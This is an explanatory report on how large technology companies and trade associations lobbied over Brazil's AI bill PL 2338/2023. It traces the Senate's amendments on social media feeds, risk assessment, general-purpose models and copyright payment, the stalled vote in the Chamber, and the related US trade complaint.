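# Big Tech lobbying on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

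## The bill, its path through Congress and the three disputed parts

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would set general rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. As of early December 2026, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several trade associations have worked to narrow three parts of the bill: its classification of AI systems by risk, its duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders for the works they use. Digital-rights groups, artists and journalists' organisations have opposed these efforts.

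### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to draft an AI bill, with the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur, the member who writes the text. The Chamber had already passed a much lighter bill, PL 21/2020, made up mostly of principles. The commission proposed something closer to the AI Act that the European Union was then negotiating, with rights for people affected by AI systems and stricter duties for riskier systems. Pacheco introduced the draft under his own name on 3 May 2023.

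That August the Senate created a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine the bill together with older ones on the same subject. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it and Senator Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, according to the Senado Federal's *Proposta Plano de Trabalho* (2023). The committee took almost sixteen months to do its work, although its chair for the day had reminded members at an October meeting that they had at most 120 days (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023).

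The Senado Federal's official log of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists the postponements that took up much of 2024. Gomes filed his first report on 7 June with a substitute text, a full rewrite that legislators vote on in place of the original. The committee cancelled its meeting of 12 June. On 18 June Gomes presented a new version, two senators asked for time to study it, and the committee agreed to more hearings, held from 1 to 3 July. Gomes read out a further revision on 4 July. Senator Marcos Rogério then asked the committee to postpone both the debate and the vote, and on 9 July it postponed the matter again.

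After one more hearing in September, on self-regulation, there was no further action on the bill until Gomes read another version on 28 November. A meeting planned for 3 December was postponed by two days. The log includes procedural reasons for only some of these delays, so it doesn't show whether anyone outside the Senate had asked for them.

The committee approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024, after the parties reached an agreement (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and asked the full Senate to treat the bill as urgent. By the day of the floor vote, senators had filed another 45 amendments. Of these, 14 were withdrawn by their author, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The parties dropped all their requests for separate votes on single provisions, so the Senate voted on the text as a whole on 10 December. Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão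 and Magno Malta.

### Two years in the Chamber

The Senate did not send the bill to the Chamber of Deputies until 17 March 2025. In April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for it by order (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). Motta picked Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had been rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform, to write the Chamber's version, and Luísa Canziani became the committee's chair. A special committee normally has 40 plenary sessions to finish its work, though the Chamber can extend that deadline, according to Congresso em Foco.

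The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled committee hearings from June to September 2025, after which Ribeiro would write a report for the members to debate and vote on. The hearings roughly followed this plan. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a data protection research organisation, counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September. But the committee was still travelling in late November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza that Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for its members in *Informação Técnica*, and the year ended without a vote.

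A vote looked close in June 2026. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main items in Congress for the coming week. Two days later, Motta ruled out a vote. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that he gave three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished the report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate about the text. A bill blocks the agenda when the president has marked it as urgent and it passes its constitutional deadline, because the house must then deal with it before most other business.

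The third reason follows from article 65 of the constitution, which requires a bill passed by one house to be reviewed by the other. If the reviewing house approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president of the republic to sign or veto. If the reviewing house rejects it, the bill fails, and if it amends the bill, the text returns to the house where it began. PL 2338 began in the Senate, which could accept or reject the Chamber's changes but not write new ones. The Senate could therefore throw out everything Ribeiro had altered and send its own text of December 2024 to the president. This gave Motta reason to want an agreement with the Senate first. It also means that a company that wins a concession in the Chamber still has to get it past the Senate.

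By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached, as Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported. News coverage up to 4 December contains no mention of a finished report from Ribeiro or a vote.

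The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill that came from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a special committee does not. If the deputies do not vote before the legislature ends, the next Chamber will have to choose a new way of handling the bill, possibly with another rapporteur.

### How the bill works

The Senate's text sorts AI systems by what people use them for and how much harm that use could do. It bans those in the highest category, excessive risk, which includes systems designed to manipulate people into harming themselves or others, systems that help to produce child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons, and systems that public authorities use to rank people by their social behaviour and unfairly limit their access to services. The bill also bans real-time facial recognition and similar remote identification in public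 places, with exceptions for criminal justice that rights groups consider too broad.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to extra requirements. The bill's list of high-risk areas includes hiring and managing workers, access to education, eligibility for essential services, medical diagnosis, the courts, border control and running critical infrastructure. The developer and the organisation using the system must document how it works, test its reliability, take measures against discriminatory results and arrange for human oversight. They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of the system's risks to fundamental rights and the steps taken against those risks. People affected by the system's decisions can ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. For systems below this tier, the duties are light, such as telling people that they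 are dealing with an AI system.

Suppose, for example, that a software company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants.

- **The ranking itself** is high-risk, because the bill's list covers the screening and evaluation of candidates. The software company and the employer share the duties above, and a rejected applicant can demand an explanation and a human review.
- **A crime score** would change the picture. If the company added a feature that used applicants' personality traits or past behaviour to estimate how likely they were to commit a crime, that feature would fall under the ban.
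- **A scheduling assistant** that only books interviews, with no influence on who gets the job, would normally stay outside the high-risk tier.

Classification depends on how a system is used, so the same underlying model could be part of any of these products. Much of the lobbying therefore concerns the list, because adding or removing an area determines whether a whole line of business is subject to the duties.

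General-purpose models fit badly into such a scheme because a large language model has no single use, and its developer cannot know every product that others will build on it. The bill therefore gives these models their own rules. The developer must make a preliminary assessment of the model's risks, including whether it poses systemic risk, which the text describes in terms of significant harm to the fundamental rights of individuals and society. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, the developer must also test for foreseeable harms and reduce them, document those that remain, and publish a summary of the training data. These harms include damage to information integrity, the bill's term for a reliable, diverse and accurate information environment.

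The Brazilian text sets no computing threshold for systemic risk, unlike the EU's AI Act, which presumes such risk once training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Regulators would therefore have considerable room to decide which models qualify, giving developers a strong interest in who the regulators are and how they interpret the definition. In the hiring example, the company that trained the underlying model would bear the systemic-risk duties. The employer would have to assess only its own use of the tool, not the model as a whole.

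The third disputed part is copyright remuneration. A developer that uses protected works to build commercial AI must disclose which works it used and pay the rights holders, who can also refuse permission. Research institutions, libraries, museums and archives are exempt when they have no commercial purpose. The bill leaves the price to negotiation with individual rights holders or bodies that represent many of them, and the developer's size is one of the factors. The cost to a company like Google therefore can't be calculated from the text and could be small or very large. The duty to pay was still part of the bill before the Chamber in November 2026, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described what it would mean for news publishers.

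The SIA, a national system of regulators coordinated by Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, would enforce the law. Existing agencies would supervise AI in their own fields, with the central bank overseeing credit scoring and the health regulator overseeing medical devices. The ANPD would cover sectors without a regulator. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation or, for companies, 2 per cent of the group's turnover in Brazil.

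### The Fake News Bill and the move behind the scenes

The technology companies had fought an earlier Brazilian bill much more openly. PL 2630/2020, known as the Fake News Bill, would have held online platforms responsible for how they handle illegal content and required them to pay for the journalism they carry. The Chamber planned to vote on it on 2 May 2023. The day before, Google placed a link under the search box on its Brazilian home page to an article arguing that the bill could increase confusion about what is true and false. Meta also published objections. The rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked for a postponement when the bill appeared to lack the votes, and it stalled. Pacheco introduced the AI bill on 3 May.

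The government's consumer-protection office ordered Google to label its campaign message as advertising or be fined R$1 million an hour, and Google took the link down. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, ordered the federal police to question executives of Google and Meta. He later opened an inquiry into managers at Google and the messaging service Telegram, which had sent its users a message against the bill. The police concluded that Google and Telegram had abused their economic power. Google denied running a smear campaign. Moraes closed the inquiry in 2024 at the request of the prosecutor general.

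Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a column of 23 November, describes a "big tech caucus" of deputies who have held up two bills, the AI bill and another on competition in digital markets. In this account, the companies plan to delay a vote for as long as possible and, when that stops working, to remove the substance of the text and leave the difficult questions to later regulation. Leitão's most concrete evidence concerns the competition bill. Two industry associations, Conselho Digital and Alai, sent letters and briefing material to deputies' offices asking them not to vote on it. When the bill came off the agenda, the deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated in a video that presented the issue as state interference and did not mention the companies that had asked for the delay.

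Working through associations and deputies may have appealed to companies after 2023 because an association can make a request without any one company putting its name to it, and a deputy can defend the same position as a matter of free speech. But companies also took part openly. A government-relations manager from Google Brazil spoke at the CTIA's hearing of 3 July 2024, in the same session as the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, according to the Senado Federal log.

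Leitão's claim about the AI bill also has less support than the claim about competition, because the column cites no document or named source for the companies' plan. The caucus could postpone the vote on the competition bill but not prevent it. Within two weeks the Chamber had passed the bill, a result that Motta welcomed in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The same deputies may have contributed to the AI bill's long wait, but Motta's own reasons, an unfinished report and no deal with the Senate, would be enough to explain the delay of June 2026.

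Outsiders have trouble telling these explanations apart partly because Brazil has no law regulating lobbying. The Chamber passed a lobbying bill in 2022, but it has not become law. Officials in the federal executive must publish their meetings with representatives of private interests, but that rule does not apply to Congress. Companies lobbying Congress do not have to register their lobbyists, report what they spend on them or disclose which legislators they met.

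## What the companies and their opponents asked for

Despite the lack of disclosure rules, both sides stated their aims publicly in position papers and Senate testimony. The industry spoke mostly through associations. The Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial (CIRIA), an alliance of 13 organisations, sent the CTIA an open letter on 7 November 2023. Its members included ABES, the Brazilian Association of Software Companies, and Alai, one of the two groups that later wrote to deputies about the competition bill.

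A year later a wider group signed Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a letter against the bill's copyright rules. Brasscom represents information-technology companies, but nine of the 22 associations that signed represented farmers or their suppliers, including garlic growers and seed producers. They argued that farms would become less competitive if developers trained fewer models on Brazilian data. Their signatures may have influenced senators more than those of software firms alone would have.

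The companies' opponents included digital-rights groups, musicians, children's authors and the voice actors who dub foreign films. Most of them wanted the bill to pass. On 3 December 2024, two days before the committee vote, Data Privacy Brasil backed Eduardo Gomes's text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), but protested that the text had weakened workers' protection against automation. The group belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights organisations that was also campaigning for the bill and against cuts to it.

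The federal government also defended the bill, though some other supporters doubted its commitment. In late November 2024, an article in Brasil de Fato accused the government of helping to dismantle the proposal in negotiations over the text.

### Risk classification

In its letter, CIRIA asked senators to drop the bill's ready-made risk categories and let each sector's regulator write its own rules. It gave the example of the civil aviation agency, ANAC, which had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023, and asked who could be better placed to supervise AI in aircraft. It also asked the committee to extend its deadline, wait for international talks on AI to finish, and consider PL 21/2020, the lighter bill that the Chamber had already passed. At least part of the industry was therefore openly asking for more time in 2023, although this doesn't show that the request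 caused any particular postponement.

By mid-2024 the argument had moved to the list of high-risk uses. Ana Bialer, a consultant for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, compared it with the EU's AI Act at a hearing on 1 July, recorded in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Bialer described the European list as closed, whereas the Brazilian text let regulators add new uses. The EU also exempts a system on its list if the system only

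- carries out a narrow procedural task,
- improves work that a person has already done,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or
- prepares material for a later assessment.

The Brazilian text let a company ask regulators to take its system off the list but gave no criteria for their decision. Bialer gave the example of the courts, where software that summarises case files could help with an enormous backlog without deciding any case.

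The missing exemptions were a real gap, but the two lists differ less than Bialer suggested, because the European Commission can also add uses to the EU's list within the areas the law already names.

Patricia Peck, a lawyer on the national cybersecurity committee, said at the same hearing that an open list worries investors. A company may spend years developing a system, she said, and then see regulators move it into the high-risk tier, which brings new costs, or even ban it.

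Supporters of an open list replied that Congress cannot amend a law every time the technology changes. Samara Castro, from the president's communications secretariat, told the CTIA on 3 July that the risk-based approach would make the law "future-proof". Some businesses agreed. At the same hearing, Ivo Mósca of Febraban, the banks' federation, said Gomes had found a balance by shortening the fixed list and giving regulators more freedom to add and remove uses (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). Banks already answer to the central bank, which would supervise their AI under the bill, so they had less reason to fear an unfamiliar regulator. Even Marcos Pontes, the senator who led the case against Gomes's text, wanted a council that included regulators, industry and scientists to update the risk tables regularly. Much of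 the disagreement was therefore about who would change the list and by what criteria.

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) made a broader complaint. Its speaker on 1 July, Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, showed a map of 37 countries on which Brazil was by far the most restrictive. He also said that the bill would block every project in a national research network on AI in manufacturing. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which does not forbid high-risk systems. One of his examples was a factory robot that slows down when a worker's pupils, sweat and heartbeat show nervousness. The July text listed biometric recognition of emotions as high-risk, so the robot might have needed an impact assessment. He said the project had already needed approval from a research ethics committee.

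The item on the high-risk list that mattered most to the internet companies covered social media feeds. The July text classed large-scale automated content recommendation as high-risk if it was meant to maximise the time people spend on a service. Felipe França, director of Conselho Digital, said that this would regulate an everyday technology without naming the harm it was meant to prevent. It would cover a feed that shows football to a football fan. He suspected that the real target was disinformation, which he thought belonged in the Fake News Bill.

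ABES took up the same point in *Brasil poderá ficar fora do desenvolvimento de IA*, a paper dated 2 December 2024. It called the item a serious risk to free expression because a body chosen by the executive would regulate how platforms distribute content. It asked the Senate to delete the item and all of article 15, which let regulators extend the list. Failing that, it wanted only a specific law to be able to add content recommendation to the list. ABES also proposed replacing high-risk "systems" with high-risk "uses" in article 15, so it evidently expected the article might survive.

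Data Privacy Brasil wanted to keep the rule on feeds because recommendation systems can harm their users. Castro, speaking for the government, argued similarly that most people encounter AI on social networks and that the law should limit the damage those networks do. The free-expression objection has some merit, since regulators would have had to decide what counts as a risk in a feed. But the high-risk label itself would have required platforms to assess and document their systems, not to remove or demote any post.

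### Systemic-risk systems

ABES objected that the bill presumed all generative AI to be risky, whatever people used it for. It wanted the special duties for general-purpose and generative models, in Articles 29 and 30 of the November 2024 text, to apply only to models used for high-risk purposes. Otherwise, it argued, developers would have to pay for complex compliance work on harmless products, and small companies would suffer most.

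The association also wanted a narrower definition of systemic risk. The bill's wording could cover almost any widely used model. ABES proposed using definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers can check before training whether a model will reach such a threshold, but this one was ten times the EU's. In the US order, it triggered a duty to report to the government rather than safety duties. President Trump revoked the order seven weeks after ABES published its paper.

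ABES's proposal to tie the duties to high-risk uses would also have let a developer release a very capable model without those duties if it did not count as high-risk, even if others later put it to dangerous uses. ABES's paper was not entirely consistent, because it endorsed industry's call for a law limited to excessive-risk systems, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but its amendment would have left many general-purpose models with no special duties.

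In a related objection, Data Privacy Brasil accused industry in its note of trying to exempt several stages of development and prototyping from the bill's basic commitments to impact assessment. The developer of a general-purpose model chooses the data during those stages and can still change the design easily.

ABES also asked the Senate to delete references to information integrity, freedom of expression, access to information and democratic pluralism from two other articles. It saw these references as another way for the executive to gain power over online content. Castro had told the CTIA in July that the bill's approach to information integrity followed guidance from the OECD and the United Nations. This rebuts the charge that Brazil had invented the concept, but leaves open how broadly a Brazilian regulator could apply it.

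### Copyright remuneration

ABES and the associations that signed Brasscom's letter wanted the copyright chapter removed from the bill and the subject left to separate legislation. As a fallback, ABES proposed removing the duty to identify each work used in training, allowing data mining for commercial purposes, and deleting the articles on payment. The associations' fallback was to ask senators to declare AI training lawful but let rights holders opt out. They called the existing text the strictest copyright regime for AI training in the world.

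França could not see how a developer would list every protected work in a collection like Common Crawl, an American archive that had copied more than 250 billion web pages over 17 years and supplied much of the text used to train early GPT models. He preferred the rule in PL 21/2020, under which training on a work would not infringe copyright as long as it did not harm the work's normal commercial use. Under that rule, a model could learn English from episodes of *Friends* but could not write a new script for the series.

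The artists rejected the idea that companies should be excused from paying for works because they use so many. Andrea Taubman, president of an association of children's writers and illustrators, responded to a comparison of creative works to a petrol station that fuels AI by saying that nobody expects to fill the tank without the owner's consent and drive off without paying. Frejat, who spoke for the musicians' groups Procure Saber and GAP, said that companies had already mined Brazilian music without permission and owed its authors an explanation.

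An opt-out leaves authors to find out about the training and object in time, and it does little for songs already in a model. Brasscom's fallback was close to the EU's rule, which lets developers mine publicly available works unless the owner has reserved them. The Brazilian text started from requiring permission for commercial AI.

The two sides also disagreed about whether companies should pay for works they had already used. ABES said the November text had added such payment, and that this could force companies to "untrain" their models. Frejat argued that a law ignoring past use would have let companies keep what they had taken.

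Industry's main economic argument was that developers would train their models elsewhere. ABES said that data centres would lose business and that models would have less information about Brazil. França said that some language models used in Europe contained no European data because developers did not trust the law there. Fábio Azevedo, president of the dubbing artists' association Dublar, answered that the large developers were already abroad, mostly in the United States and China. He knew of no AI company in Brazil that specialised in dubbing, so he saw little local industry to drive away.

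Whether companies would move training abroad depends partly on what triggers the duty to pay. If a company had to pay only for training inside Brazil, it could avoid the cost by using a data centre in another country. If it had to pay to sell its product to Brazilians, it would owe the money wherever it trained, though it might leave Brazilian works out of the training data or stay out of the market. Neither ABES nor the Brasscom letter gave a figure for the cost, which would depend on later negotiation.

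It is also unclear who would receive the money. Musicians have organisations that can negotiate for them, but most web page owners do not. Azevedo offered some evidence that bargaining can work, saying that Brazilian voice actors had persuaded most of the big distributors to accept contract terms on transparency and payment when recordings of their voices train AI. But these companies already hired the actors, and Azevedo said he wanted a law because others had refused to negotiate at all.

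The artists also lobbied. The singer Marisa Monte told the hearing that her group had met committee members and Gomes's staff and proposed changes on transparency, payment and regulation. Frejat wanted the Ministry of Culture, rather than a council of several bodies, to have the final say on copyright. Azevedo mentioned a letter to the senators signed by many organisations and asked the committee to approve the bill with its copyright provisions, for the sake of journalists as well as artists. Castro supported payment for professional creators and described culture as an economic sector that the law could strengthen.

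### What Google said in its own name

Ana Cecília Oliveira, Google Brazil's government-relations manager, said that AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly, and that the bill's text had improved a great deal. She did not ask the CTIA to abandon the bill, but went on to raise three subjects.

Google wanted sector regulators to lead, self-regulation to play a strategic part, and no single central approach to general-purpose AI. It considered the high-risk definition too broad, particularly for systems that recommend or moderate content. Oliveira said that people upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute and that machine learning had helped the company remove more than 20 million unsuitable videos in 2023. This was a better argument for protecting moderation tools than for exempting feeds, because the July text covered recommendation aimed at keeping people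 on a service, which is a different purpose from finding and removing abuse. Oliveira also asked that existing law, including Brazil's 2014 internet law, continue to govern harm caused by content that users post.

Google asked the committee not to let copyright rules make AI training more expensive, and cited Japan and Singapore as having friendlier rules. Oliveira argued that AI learns from varied information much as people do, and that costly rules could keep models from reflecting Brazilian culture. She did not ask for the copyright chapter to be removed, though ABES and the Brasscom signatories later did.

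Brasil de Fato reported in December 2024 that the CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are linked to specific demands through trade associations. This is weaker evidence than testimony, because a company can help pay for an association's campaigns without sharing every position the association takes.

### The complaint to the US government

One of those associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), receives funding from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, among others. In October 2024, before the Senate vote, it sent the US government a list of Brazilian measures it considered trade barriers. In *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s interests*, the journalist Natalia Viana (2025) writes that CCIA complained that the AI bill imposed "excessive reporting obligations" for both high-risk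 and low-risk products and a duty to pay for any Brazilian content used in training. The duty in the Senate's text is narrower, covering only protected works used for commercial AI.

CCIA asked the US government to monitor the AI rules for discrimination against American companies and for compliance with international agreements. It went further on another bill, about "digital sovereignty", asking Washington to urge Brazil to reject it.

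In July 2025 President Trump announced higher tariffs on Brazilian goods and ordered an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows penalties for unfair trade practices. CCIA's president welcomed the investigation within minutes, according to Viana. The notice from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), covered subjects as different as digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

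Other American businesses used the investigation to raise the AI bill. In comments filed in August 2025, the National Foreign Trade Council listed it among several "harmful digital policy measures" that Brazil was considering, and said these would target American companies or affect them disproportionately (NFTC 2025). The American consumer group Public Citizen and Data Privacy Brasil's research arm opposed the investigation in a joint submission, *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR-2025-0043* (2025), which referred to Brazil's "supposedly illegal and unfair trade practices".

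The US government ruled against Brazil on 29 May 2026 and proposed 25 per cent tariffs on its goods, with some exemptions, according to EY's *USTR issues Section 301 determination on Brazil* (2026). The AI bill was not among the reasons. In comments dated 1 July, CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among nine further barriers that the ruling had not addressed, and asked USTR to keep pursuing them with Brazil. It did not ask for tariffs over the AI bill, and it asked USTR to exempt used goods from the proposed tariffs and to consult businesses before extending them to electrical transformers, which data centres need.

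CCIA therefore got a US investigation of Brazil's digital policies, but not a finding against the AI bill. The threat of tariffs could still have made deputies more cautious about passing it, but showing that would require evidence from the deputies themselves.

### Aims and results

The papers and testimony are good evidence of what each side wanted, though each may have opened by asking for more than it expected to get. ABES and the Brasscom signatories both named a second choice, which gives a better idea of what they would have accepted.

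ABES said that Gomes's November text was better than his July version, while Data Privacy Brasil complained that it had set back workers' rights. Both comments suggest that the bill had moved towards industry on some points. But this is weak evidence of the companies' influence, because Gomes was also negotiating with the government and other senators, and could have made a change to win their votes or because he agreed with it.

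## What changed in the text, according to the Senate's records

As rapporteur, Gomes had to recommend a decision on every amendment filed in committee, and he gave reasons for many of his recommendations. By 5 December 2024, senators had filed 198 amendments and withdrawn four of them. Going by the lists in the Senado Federal's transcript of that day's meeting, Gomes accepted 84 in whole or in part and rejected 110.

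How much the bill changed depends on which earlier version the final text is compared with. Several provisions that companies fought in 2024 were not in the bill Pacheco introduced in 2023. Gomes added them, and they appear in the June 2024 draft attached to his written opinion (Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*). The Senate's final text is stricter than the 2023 bill on general-purpose models and copyright, but weaker than the June draft on social media, risk assessment and child sexual abuse material.

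| Provision | 2023 bill | June 2024 draft | Text passed on 10 December 2024 | Amendments Gomes cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Not on the high-risk list (art. 17) | High-risk (art. 14, XIII) | Not on the list (art. 14) | 153, 165, 183 |
| Harm to information integrity as a ground for adding high-risk uses | No (art. 18) | Yes (art. 15, XI) | No (art. 15) | 153 |
| Clause protecting free expression online | None | None | Art. 77 | 157 |
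| Regulators' power to add high-risk uses | Yes (art. 18) | Yes (arts. 15–16) | Yes, with a stronger duty to give reasons (arts. 15–16) | 172 |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Duty (art. 13) | Duty (art. 12) | Good practice for most systems (art. 12) | 146 |
| Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Duty (art. 22) | Duty (arts. 25–31) | Duty with fewer requirements (from art. 25) | 63, 65, 66 and seven others |
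| Duties for general-purpose models | No separate regime | Full duties for all such models (arts. 32–34) | Full duties only for systemic risk (arts. 29–30) | None for the narrowing |
| Copyright remuneration | None | Terms to be settled in a regulatory trial (art. 63) | Duty to pay for commercial use (art. 65) | 191 and seven others, for late changes |
| Systems that produce child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on systems that make it possible (art. 13, IV) | Ban on systems with that purpose (art. 13, I) | None |
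| Protection of workers | No separate section | Guidelines (art. 55) | Guidelines, including on training | 53 |

Most of the final changes came within about a week. On 28 November the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, gave senators until 2 December to propose amendments to Gomes's new version. They submitted 47 on the last day, according to the Senate's log. Gomes filed a revised text on 3 December and presented the last version two days later. The full Senate passed that version on 10 December, changing only the wording of Article 44.

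### Social media feeds and information integrity

The industry's clearest success was the removal of social media feeds from the high-risk list. In June, Gomes had defended their inclusion, writing that recommendation systems on large platforms could bias debates, including political ones, and confine people to groups that repeat the same ideas. The version he read on 28 November still classed the feeds as high-risk.

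A week later Gomes took them out, citing amendments by Senators Marcos Rogério (153), Mecias de Jesus (165) and Izalci Lucas (183). He now called the item "excessively generic" and said its technical imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors and on freedom of expression. He rejected amendments 177 and 179, which would have kept the item or reworded it, even though rewording could have addressed the imprecision.

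Another rejected amendment, number 189, by Rogério Carvalho of the governing Workers' Party, would have classified large-scale content distribution as high-risk on services open to minors. Gomes replied that the bill already protected minors by banning systems for producing child sexual abuse material. That ban does not cover most of what a feed shows to a child.

Gomes also used amendment 153 to narrow the grounds on which regulators could add high-risk uses, removing harm to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. He deleted article 31, which had linked generative AI to information integrity. ABES had asked for such deletions in its 2 December paper.

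Marcos Rogério, a member of Gomes's party, read the committee the bill's wording on information integrity and asked who would decide which information was reliable. He said the wording could have led to a "ministry of truth" and was now gone. This overstated the change, because information integrity remained one of the bill's founding principles. Gomes also rejected Rogério's amendment 154, on a similar subject, and kept the closing words of article 42, on reporting serious incidents.

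Brasil de Fato reported that the deletions were part of a political deal. One person it interviewed said Gomes's allies, supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro, had pressed for them as a condition for moving the bill forward. The same person thought the deletions might have little effect because the founding principle survived. A principle can guide a court or a regulator, but it does not give either a specific ground for classifying a system as high-risk.

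### The late addition of article 77

Under article 77, only specific legislation can regulate the circulation of online content in ways that may affect free expression. This includes regulating the use of AI to moderate or recommend content, so regulators cannot put feeds back on the high-risk list by themselves. ABES had asked for a rule like this as a fallback if the Senate kept article 15, but the industry got both the rule and the removal of feeds from the list.

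The article came from Rogério's amendment 157. He justified it by citing the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the three-part test used to judge limits on speech. The test's first part, legality, requires a clear law to set out any restriction in advance. He applied this to AI used for moderation and recommendation, and argued that regulators should not be able to restrict speech through rules that rank below a law.

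Two articles by the Brazilian news site Núcleo differ on whether the committee accepted Rogério's amendment. Rogério filed six amendments on 2 December. Gomes accepted number 157 in full and numbers 151, 153 and 158 in part, and rejected numbers 152 and 154. Number 157 is missing from the list of accepted amendments that Gomes filed on 3 December but appears in the list of 5 December, which may explain some of the confusion. The committee had postponed its vote by two days, and no other amendment's status changed in that time.

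Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said before the committee vote that his side would reopen amendments 153 and 157 on the Senate floor. The parties then dropped their requests for separate votes, so the Senate never voted on either amendment alone.

### Lighter rules on assessing risk

The June draft required developers and the organisations using their systems to carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's level of risk before putting it on the market or into use, and to keep the record for five years. A high-risk result triggered the much longer algorithmic impact assessment.

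On 28 November Gomes made the first step a voluntary good practice for companies. He partly credited amendment 146, by Senator Mara Gabrilli, and said the change would encourage a proactive attitude to risk "instead of mere regulatory compliance" (Senado Federal). Developers of general-purpose models still have to carry out the assessment.

For other systems, the duty to assess high-risk uses remains, but a company no longer has to record why it believes its product falls outside them. For example, a firm that sells software for allocating shifts might decide that the high-risk rules on managing workers do not apply. A regulator could have asked for the assessment behind that decision under the June draft, but under the final text that assessment may not exist, and the regulator would first have to notice the product.

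Gomes also trimmed the impact assessment. He partly accepted ten amendments, by Marcos Pontes, Laércio Oliveira, Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus and Marcos Rogério, to remove what he called excessive requirements. When senators asked for further cuts in December, he refused, saying he had already loosened the rules considerably to encourage economic freedom.

Two smaller changes in November also favoured companies. Gomes dropped the requirement that those responsible for a high-risk system appoint a governance officer, saying that he did not want to interfere with companies' internal structures. He also accepted Lucas's amendment 104, which removed large-scale use as a ground for high-risk status. Gomes argued that this criterion would cover too many AI systems because most are trained on large amounts of data. But in the June draft, "large scale" referred to the number of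 people affected, the geographical area, and how long and how often people used the system, not to the amount of training data.

### What the industry did not get

Gomes refused to close the high-risk list. Viana had tried early on to take away the regulators' power to update it, and Gomes answered in June that legislation moves too slowly for a technology that keeps producing new uses. In December he added that a fixed list would give a company with a dangerous but unlisted product an unfair advantage over companies whose products were listed.

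He did strengthen regulators' duty to justify each addition, in response to Amendment 172, by Jesus. This partly answered the complaint that companies could not predict what regulators would do, though article 77 protects only online content from new classifications.

Gomes also rejected four amendments to limit the duties on general-purpose and generative AI: numbers 163 and 164 by Jesus, 184 by Lucas and 198 by Oliveira. He said the text already made clear that these duties applied to systems with systemic risk. The June draft had been much broader, requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to test it with independent experts, reduce its energy use and keep technical documents for ten years. The companies had therefore gained a good deal by December, even though all four amendments failed. In the other direction, Gomes accepted a proposal by Senator Alessandro Vieira to include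 generative AI in article 30.

Several other requests failed:

- **Seats for business.** Amendment 150 would have given employers' confederations representatives in the SIA, the new system of regulators. Gomes said that the SIA existed to coordinate public bodies.
- **Changes of purpose.** Three amendments would have let a company put an existing system to a new use without changing its legal role. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can change the level of risk.
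- **Penalties.** Gomes rejected amendment 173, on the bill's sanctions.
- **Tax-free zones for data centres.** Viana proposed these in amendment 155. Gomes feared that duty-free imports would hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

The companies did better on who would regulate them. Google and CIRIA had both wanted sector regulators to take the lead. Gomes clarified in article 47 that the central authority would act only where an economic activity had no regulator.

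### Copyright

On copyright, the 2023 bill only exempted certain uses, such as text and data mining by research institutions, and did not require payment for training data. Gomes's June draft required developers to disclose the protected works they used and let rights holders refuse permission. But it left payment to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a public authority would work out the rules. The text the Senate passed in December itself requires payment to rights holders.

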